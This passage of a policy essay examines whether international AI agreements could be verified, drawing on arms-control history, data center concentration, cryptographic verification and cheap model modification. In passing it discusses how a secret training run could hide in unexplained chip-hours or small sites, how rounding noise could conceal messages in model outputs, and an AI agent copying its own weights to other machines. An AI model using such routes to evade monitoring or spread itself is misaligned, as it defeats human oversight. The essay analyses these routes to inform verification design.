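| **Many uses** | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (16 episodes, including warships and tanks) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (5 episodes, including cyber weapons) |

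The data cover 24 weapons technologies, divided into 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, so this record is less impressive than it looks.

Technologies that moved between zones are better evidence, because the same two superpowers negotiated before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

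Space technology moved in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans could not prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Better spy satellites may also explain the missile agreements, although Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered on its own.

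### A pessimistic forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because it will be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one, and any sign of its purpose may be hidden in its code. Inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and states would refuse because the same methods might run other weapons or valuable products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

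The forecast concerns military uses of AI, and only part of it applies to a limit on large training runs. Inspectors enforcing a compute threshold would not have to judge a model's purpose, but they would still have to tell training from other work on the same chips. The worry about integration applies almost unchanged, because the chips that train a model can also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

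The data also provide little evidence about chips and data centers, because Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components or means of production. In the online appendix, they score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. But they warn against counting such technologies as support for the theory, because governments had little reason to limit them. The data therefore contain no case in which states wanted to limit something like AI chips and failed.

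Nuclear technology, in which Vaynman and Volpe include the production of bomb material, is the closest success. States accepted intrusive inspections of that production, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear plants from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a reactor learns very little about tanks, but one at a data center might learn about many other activities.

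### The same scores, different outcomes

Chemistry and biology are difficult for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 identical scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and military integration is low while civilian integration is high. Yet they place chemistry in the zone where states accept intrusive inspections and biology in the dead zone.

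Their appendix attributes the difference to whether military or commercial secrets mattered more in each negotiation. In chemistry, the armed forces saw few risks in inspection. Domestic regulators already inspected chemical companies, whose processes were old and widely known, with few secrets worth stealing. Biotechnology companies wanted to protect the new discoveries they were making, so commercial secrecy took priority.

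This is plausible as history, but it means the pair can't test the theory. Elsewhere in the article, Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets. On that assumption, biology should have ended up with inspectors, as chemistry did. They avoided this result only by choosing which score to use after seeing how each debate had gone. Airships, the only other technology with low military and high civilian integration, also count as highly integrated, which leaves chemistry as the exception.

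### How two industries met the inspectors

Another possible explanation is that governments and companies handled the two industries differently. Negotiations on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980. After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, negotiators turned to the thousands of civilian plants that inspectors might visit. Chemical companies were used to outside scrutiny and helped write procedures to protect trade secrets. Several governments also held trial inspections at working plants during the negotiations, which let companies see what a visit would involve.

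The result was managed access, which lets the host of a CWC challenge inspection clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn the rest of a recipe. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

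Each of these protections can make detection less likely. If a site has 40 buildings and banned work takes place in one of them, inspectors who choose ten at random have only a 25 percent chance of entering the right one. Nobody knows how well the rules would work against a hostile host, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Routine industry inspections provide better evidence, since companies have hosted them for almost 30 years. On these visits, OPCW inspectors can run their analysis software in a mode that reports only chemicals on an agreed list.

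PhRMA, the trade association for American drug companies, opposed routine visits under the BWC protocol and would accept only investigations of specific accusations. Vaynman and Volpe describe the biotechnology industry's opposition as active and strong, in contrast to the chemical industry's eventual cooperation.

Technology explains some of this resistance, because a competitor can regrow a valuable strain from a few stolen cells, whereas a stolen drop of insecticide shows only what the product contains. The concern about foreign visitors also had a precedent, because Russian experts had visited two Pfizer sites in the 1990s. But a history of domestic regulation cannot explain why only chemical companies cooperated, because the US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories too. In 12 trial visits, other countries also found that hosts could protect confidential information.

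American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to want their government to join the CWC, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Drug companies had no obvious commercial reason to support the protocol.

The treatment of the two industries therefore probably mattered, but it does not fully explain the protocol's collapse. Ward does not mention industry opposition in his account of the failure, and agreement with the drug companies would not have settled the disputes over definitions and export controls.

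AI developers have not taken a common position on foreign inspectors. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wants independent auditors to work inside AI companies, which makes his company sound more like the chemical firms of the 1980s than the drug firms of the 1990s. But a company can admit auditors much more easily than foreign inspectors, because it can sue an auditor, while an inspector may report to a rival government.

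### What a data center would reveal

Much of what inspectors would ask for has uses beyond inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists several examples, and the table adds others that follow from the methods described so far.

| What inspectors might request | What it could show about compliance | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A list of chips and their connections | Whether the site could exceed a limit | How quickly the country could mobilize its computing, and where its bottlenecks are |
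| Records of when the chips were busy | Whether any chip-hours are missing | How often the developer runs experiments and how often its equipment fails |
| Copies of network traffic | Whether separate groups of chips are training together | How the developer divides up its model, and what customers ask it if the traffic is readable |
| Code, data and snapshots | Whether the declared training took place | The training methods and the model itself |

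Inspectors may also be able to work out a secret, such as how much data a developer trained on, from figures that look harmless. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors learn from the size of a snapshot that the model has a trillion weights. They can divide 10^26 by 6 × 10^12 and conclude that the developer used about 17 trillion tokens.

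Military work makes the problem worse. A company may rent part of a site to an intelligence agency, and even encrypted records could show when the agency suddenly needed more chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to build AI data centers away from other data centers and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

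That would help, but armed forces will want AI chips of their own. If an agreement exempted military data centers, a state could move its secret training there, but covering them would again bring inspectors close to military secrets. The chemical treaty's drafters had an easier choice, because chemical weapons belonged to specialized units and few other military activities depended on them.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

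Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes when new technology can ease the trade-off by letting inspectors see more without entering the building. A satellite can make agreements easier because it collects the same pictures with or without a treaty. An instrument that needs the host's permission helps only if the host can control what it records and confirm that it records nothing else, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control". A more powerful sensor can therefore make an agreement less likely if nobody can prove that its owner has limited it.

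Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, extends this argument to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, so that neither is surprised by the other's progress. A joint technical secretariat would receive reports on chip use. But even the secretariat's limited findings could reveal more than intended, because analysts with good AI tools could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. They could also store the data and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

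Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop. A government that fears such analysis will release less data, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement will cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the government's fear. Better AI speeds up the loop because it improves both the search for violations and the analysis of everything else.

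He uses the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as a warning. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could estimate how often an instrument would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but politicians had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

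Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". The agreed monitoring channels should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts to test what information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine data from several sources.

Even a system that gives only yes or no answers can reveal secrets. Suppose inspectors can pick any number and ask whether a training run was larger. If each question halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow the size of the run to 1/1,024 of the original range. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the question in advance or limit how often inspectors can change it.

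Daley describes the danger persuasively but does not show that the loop must end in failure. In Coe and Vaynman's model, agreement is possible when a small loss of secrecy brings a large gain in detection. Daley assumes that both governments value warning enough to accept some monitoring, though he notes that a leading country might not if it expected its lead to become permanent.

### Can inspectors learn only the answer?

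Researchers have worked on the similar problem of confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. One approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose a host says that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles but won't reveal the number. The host secretly prepares two bags, each with enough marbles to bring a cup to 100. The inspector decides at random which bag to empty into which cup, then counts the marbles in each cup. If the host is honest, both cups now contain 100 marbles, and the inspector learns nothing about the original number. If the cups held different numbers, the host could pass only by guessing the inspector's choice, so each round would have at least a 50 percent chance of exposing the lie. Five independent rounds would raise that to about 97 percent.

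Similar proofs exist for computations, but they are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof that a model with billions of weights answered a single query correctly can take hundreds of seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the proof for a model a thousand times larger would take more than a day per query.

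In a cheaper proposed method, the operator records the intermediate values of the calculation and commits to them with a single fingerprint. The checker then picks a few random paths through the model, from the answer back to the question, and the operator reveals only the values along those paths. This exposes far less than handing over the whole model. But the method was designed to let customers check whether a cloud company ran the model they paid for, which is much easier than checking a government that wants to hide a training run.

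Repeating a calculation exactly would make cheating harder to hide. The rounding differences that inspectors otherwise have to tolerate can even conceal secret messages in a model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software for running models gives results that match to the last bit if the checker knows certain details of the original set-up. The operator then has much less excuse for mismatches, but the checker has to learn more about how the operator works. The finding covers running finished models, not training them.

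The power measurements of Kimpson and colleagues involve the same trade-off. A meter on the incoming cable reveals very little about a developer's methods, but the developer could still do a lot of secret work undetected. To rule out most of that work, inspectors would also have to repeat the declared work, which would require giving someone the code and data that the meter doesn't reveal.

The two countries could compromise by repeating the work in a closed room that neither controls alone. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes adding network taps to existing data centers and sending the evidence to an isolated auditing environment, which would release only a limited result. Because the system controls how information moves, the two countries would not need to trust the same chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted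 Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that could record fingerprints of a cluster's traffic for later checks. The gateway is a schematic design, and rival governments have not tried it on each other's data centers.

Special hardware could reveal even less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that could confirm that a training run met agreed limits without disclosing its size or the model's test scores. The devices would provide no information about data centers that don't have them.

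An AI system could also act as the inspector by reading all the confidential material and reporting only whether it found a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising but underexplored, and say it depends on progress in both AI's abilities and its safety. Both sides would have to trust the AI not to miss a violation, invent one or pass on a secret.

Harack, writing for Lawfare, is optimistic that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets (Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*). The test results so far support a more cautious view. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that the methods would withstand a hostile state or protect a whole inspection system. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments needing an agreement soon would depend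 heavily on low-tech methods, including sending people into data centers. The host would then have to protect its secrets with locked doors, covered screens and escorts, much as a chemical company does.

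## Does concentration in large data centers make AI inspectable?

Inspectors can visit data centers regularly only if there are few enough of them. Frontier AI looks promising in this respect because a small number of very large sites hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. But even when a data center is easy to find, inspectors may still be unable to tell what its chips are doing, and better training methods may soon let a secret project fit into a much smaller site.

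### Why the chips gather in one place

Developers usually keep the chips for a training run together because the chips must exchange data constantly. They also favour large sites because hundreds of thousands of chips can share one substation, one cooling system and one round of permits. Where the grid cannot supply enough electricity quickly, a developer may generate its own. xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

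Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power for computing equipment, excluding cooling). About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networks, which would cost roughly the same if the owner spread them over ten towns. The need for capital therefore limits the number of owners more than it keeps the chips in one place.

### The largest sites

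Epoch AI lists these as the five largest AI data centers by power in late November 2026.

| Data center | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

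These five have 28 percent of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Together, the 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. Most of the 99 sites are in the United States.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. About a year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world total. Epoch AI has widened its search since then, so the rise doesn't show that computing has become three times as concentrated.

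The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with about 2,263 MW of power capacity by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

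### What satellites showed at Horinger

China's known sites are much smaller. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the country's largest AI data centers, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which reduces the share to about 5.5 percent.

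Horinger has about 14 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2's for the same computing capacity, so a secret project that had to use Huawei's current chips would be easier to spot than one with Nvidia's newest.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its buildings had far too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two zones, they saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured ghosting around the fans, which meant the fans were turning. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contained.

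This estimate is impressive, but its 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The pictures also could not show what the chips were computing. Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's documents to conclude that the servers were designed mainly for training and running large models, and they think the campus probably has many kinds of users.

### Fewer sites than chemistry

The table shows how often an inspectorate making 200 visits a year, as the OPCW did in 2025, could visit each site in four groups.

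| Group of sites worldwide | Number | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers tracked by Epoch AI | 99 | 6 months |
| Data centers above 10 MW (2023 estimate) | 335–1,325 | 1.7–6.6 years |
| Chemical plants open to CWC inspection | 5,072 | 25 years |
| Data centers above 0.1 MW (2023 estimate) | 10,000–30,000 | 50–150 years |

The list of 99 sites is too short, because they probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity and some are still under construction. The 10 MW group is more realistic, although it includes data centers without AI chips and the estimate predates most of the current building boom. Even at the top of that range, AI inspectors would have about a quarter as many sites to cover as chemical inspectors do.

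Biology has no comparable figure because the BWC does not require states to declare their laboratories. The United States alone has more than 200 organizations registered to hold dangerous pathogens or toxins, and a worldwide list that also included breweries and vaccine plants would probably have many thousands of entries.

AI inspectors could also afford to stay longer at each site. At Epoch AI's cost rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, more than a thousand times the OPCW's verification budget for 2026. Governments could keep a permanent team at every large data center for a tiny fraction of what the sites cost. But if an agreement covered data centers down to 0.1 MW, its inspectors would have more sites to cover than the OPCW's do.

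### A visible site can still break the rules

Concentration mainly helps inspectors establish completeness. Checking correctness can be harder at a large site, because a violation may use only a small share of its capacity. By Parshall's figures, a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The whole site could finish the run in about ten days if it worked just as efficiently.

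The chip accounts described earlier left 2 percent of the chip-hours unexplained. Two percent of the chip-hours at Colossus 2 would be enough for the secret run, and the test for a training rhythm in the site's power use might miss a run that small.

The large sites are also used for many other kinds of work. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It also notes that some of the rest runs the systems that choose adverts and posts for Google's and Meta's users.

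An inspector would often have to question a tenant as well as the owner. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. At other sites, how users divide the capacity is often secret. If one tenant replaced an advertising system with military planning software, the site could look the same from outside.

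### Do few owners make agreement easier?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Governments could therefore work out inspection procedures with a few companies, which is far simpler than consulting the owners of thousands of chemical plants. Cloud companies also need records of each customer's usage for billing, and inspectors could start from those.

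Enforcement is simpler too. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once all the chips are in monitored sites, shutting a site down is a reliable last resort, because its operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. No inspectorate has a comparable last resort for biology.

But shutting down a site the size of Colossus 2 would idle tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and could interrupt services for customers who had done nothing wrong. CWC members have never requested a challenge inspection, and a government might similarly hesitate to demand a shutdown on suspicion alone. The owners also have more to lose from an ordinary visit, since one building may contain much of a company's most valuable work.

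The burden would also fall unevenly on countries. The United States would host most of the inspections, and its government would have to accept that or limit them. Under the CWC's limit on visits per country, a country with 80 large data centers would receive at most seven visits a year. Inspectors would then reach each site about once every 11 years and lose most of the benefit of having so few sites.

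A limit on the size of sites would also affect the United States and China differently. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would force each of the five largest American sites to shrink by at least 87 percent. China's Horinger site would stay under the cap until its next building opens, which Epoch AI expects in late December 2026, and would then exceed it by only about 4 percent. Chinese officials might still object to a cap that stopped their country from catching up.

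Having few owners would therefore probably make an agreement easier to carry out once governments had signed it, but it also gives those owners, and the American government in particular, stronger reasons not to sign.

### How long would the advantage last?

Parshall's secret two-year run of 10^27 FLOP would draw about 32 MW, about three times the 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years the site needs 32 ÷ *r*^*t* megawatts, and it reaches 10 MW when:

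*t* = ln(32 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(*r*)

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the site needs 10 MW | Time until it needs 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 years | 8.5 years |

At 1 MW, the site would have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual factors of 5.3 to 1.8. They measured how well models predicted text, so the rate could be different for a particular dangerous skill.

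The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that progress has sped up, although larger training runs may explain part of that.

The 1.5-fold rate has much weaker support. Parshall takes it from Robi Rahman's 2026 study of distributed training, which assumes that methods would improve by 50 percent a year under a strict treaty like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted. A slowdown is plausible because researchers test new methods with large experiments, which the treaty would restrict. But no such treaty has been in force, so nobody has measured the effect.

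Other assumptions can shorten or lengthen these times. With Nvidia's most efficient liquid-cooled chips, the 32 MW site would need only about 18 MW today. That would fall to 10 MW in about seven months at the threefold rate, or a year and a half at the slower one.

A developer in a hurry would need a much larger site. At today's rate of progress, the longest training run worth starting is four and a half months. Finishing 10^27 FLOP in that time would take about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW on the same assumptions. At the threefold rate, the site would not shrink to 10 MW for about two and a half years. The estimate of about one year therefore applies to a developer willing to accept a model that others have already surpassed.

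The 10 MW boundary is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, but each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. It expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Even today, a two-year training run of 10^26 FLOP, enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would draw less than 10 MW.

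### The growing frontier

One reply is that computing capacity at the largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a fixed capability. If both trends continue, the most capable models will still come from sites too large to hide, and a hidden 10 MW project will fall further behind the frontier each year.

This reply is good if governments mainly fear that a rival will secretly take the lead, but much weaker if they fear a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would stay dangerous after better ones appeared, although the better ones might help with defence. The reply also fails if the agreement stops the frontier from growing, because hidden developers would be catching up with a fixed target. In that case the slower rate of improvement is more plausible,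 and governments would have perhaps three years before the hidden site needed less than 10 MW.

They could use that time to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can reach those sites afterwards. But any chips they miss become more useful as methods improve. A hidden stock of 2,000 H100s could complete only 10^26 FLOP in two years. At the threefold rate, a two-year run started on the same chips about two years from now could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP today.

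## Does AI become like biology once a model is trained?

A secret project with 2,000 chips can start from a model that somebody else has trained, instead of waiting for training methods to improve. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can now download this "open-weight" model, change it and run it without telling Moonshot.

Some argue that frontier AI resembles chemistry during training and biology afterwards. Training a frontier model takes large, visible facilities, as a chemical weapons programme does. Adapting the finished model takes far less equipment and can be done in a place that looks like any other office, much as a biologist can grow a small culture in an ordinary laboratory. If this argument is right, inspectors who monitor only large training runs will miss what is done to the models afterwards.

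### What it costs to change a finished model

The most direct way to adapt a trained model is to keep training it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes developers adapting an existing model to Indian languages this way. They used about 35,000 chip-hours for continued pretraining, 17,200 for fine-tuning, and 763 for a final stage of reinforcement learning. In continued pretraining, the model goes on predicting ordinary text. The total of about 53,000 chip-hours leaves out tests and failed runs. The chips were Nvidia H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory.

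Low-rank adaptation reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Part of a model might be a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million in all. The developer keeps this grid fixed and trains two thin ones, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, which together contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Multiplying them produces a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined this method with compressed weights to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one chip in 24 hours. Meta had used about a million chip-hours to train the original model.

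In distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's answers. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, along with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They used this data to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics.

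Reinforcement learning usually takes more computation, because the model has to attempt each problem many times before the developer can reward the better attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn its V3 model into R1-Zero, which reasons at length before answering. This training took about 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of the computation used to pretrain V3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

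A user can also get more out of a model without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem 2 percent of the time, and a program can check the answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a security test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did expert-level work with about $1,000 of computing. The model produced working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

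The table uses $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts. The first and last rows use illustrative chip numbers and a run of 10^25 FLOP for comparison. The other rows use the model's own original run for comparison.

| Method | Example | Chips and time | Cost | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training and fine-tuning | Indian-language model | 100 for 22 days | $106,000 | 0.8% |
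| Low-rank adaptation | 65-billion-weight model | 1 for 24 hours | $48 | 0.002% |
| Distillation | s1 | 16 for 26 minutes | $14 | 0.0003% |
| Reinforcement learning | R1-Zero | 512 for 8 days | $200,000 | 3.75% |
| Extra computation during use | GLM-5.3 security test | 16 for 31 hours | $1,000 | 0.007% |

These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and, for s1, the cost of training the Gemini model that generated the answers. The cheapest methods also add the least ability. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but closed little of the gap in ability on tasks the examples did not cover. Alibaba's model was already strong at mathematics before the 26 minutes of training that produced s1. Cheap modification is therefore most worrying when the original model is already close to having a dangerous ability.

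### The four tests after training

A site for modifying models can be very small. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the 512 chips used for R1-Zero would draw about 820 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hospital. Sixteen chips would draw about as much as 20 American homes. They could have done all the recorded training for the Indian-language model in four and a half months, if the model fitted into their memory. Iraq had to put up some brick walls to convert its vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, but a data center may be able to switch from a permitted fine-tuning job to a prohibited one without any visible change.

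Inspectors could still count chips, but they would have to account for how the chips are used far more precisely. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip site, 144,000 chip-hours a month were left unexplained, which is 44,000 more than R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed.

Limits on outgoing data also become less useful. At 10 megabits per second, an add-on 0.4 percent the size of a one-terabyte model would leave the site in less than an hour, and anyone who had already downloaded the original model could use the add-on.

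The evidence inside a data center also becomes weaker after training. Lineage tests may show that one model came from another, but this is not a violation if the original developer allows modification. Kimpson and colleagues treated small fine-tuning jobs as part of the innocent background in their power simulations.

Inspectors would also have to judge purposes again. Trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). An attacker would look for the same flaws. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on virology papers may do the same computations as someone preparing a model for misuse. No workable compute threshold could separate the legitimate use from the misuse in either case.

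To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the training examples or users' questions, which may include medical records and unpublished company research. These inspections would also affect thousands of organizations that have never trained a frontier model, whereas inspections of large training runs would affect only a few developers.

On all four tests, modifying a model is closer to biology than to chemistry. It happens at many small sites, its product is easy to copy, and almost every prohibited activity has a legitimate counterpart that looks the same.

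### Where the comparison with biology fails

Bacteria need only cheap nutrients to multiply, but every running copy of a model needs chips. Inspectors who track chips can therefore limit how widely a state can secretly use a model, even if they cannot find every copy.

This protection weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Most plans for tracking chips leave out consumer hardware, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. Chips are therefore a better obstacle to large-scale use of the newest models than to small-scale use of last year's.

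Weights also do not spread unaided. Spores that escape from a laboratory can infect people, as they did at Sverdlovsk, but a lost drive containing weights does nothing until somebody connects it to a computer. An AI agent that broke into other computers could in principle copy its own weights to them, which would narrow this difference, but it would still need suitable chips there to run.

The most important difference is that a developer can keep a new model under guard. Each frontier model starts with one developer, and outsiders cannot modify its weights until that developer publishes them or loses control of them. In this respect, a new model is more like smallpox, which is officially kept at only two sites, than like anthrax. Anthrax occurs in nature, so no government can lock up every source of it.

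Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview by giving it to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived, including the downloadable GLM-5.3. Another company had trained its own model and didn't need to steal Anthropic's weights. Guarding one model therefore gains time, but only an agreement that covers every capable developer could restrict access to the ability itself.

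### How soon can anyone download a frontier ability?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the scores from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each open model, he looked for the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high.

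Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier models were two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 (130 days).

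Other general comparisons give similar results. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months. But developers can train on questions similar to those in public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too short for abilities that popular tests measure badly.

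The lag also seems longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest simulation.

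All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between a developer creating an ability and the public being able to download it is probably longer than estimated. If inspectors could enter the developers' sites, they would have that extra time as well.

The lag also depends on decisions by a small number of companies. Inspectors could have monitored Moonshot and Amazon as they trained the models they later gave away. If an agreement stopped such companies from publishing their most capable models, the lag could become much longer. Without such a rule, a hidden project can start from a model that is only months behind the frontier, and each new release improves its starting point.

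### When modification becomes industrial

The two-profile argument assumes that the work after pretraining is small. That was true of R1-Zero, but some developers now put far more computation into that work.

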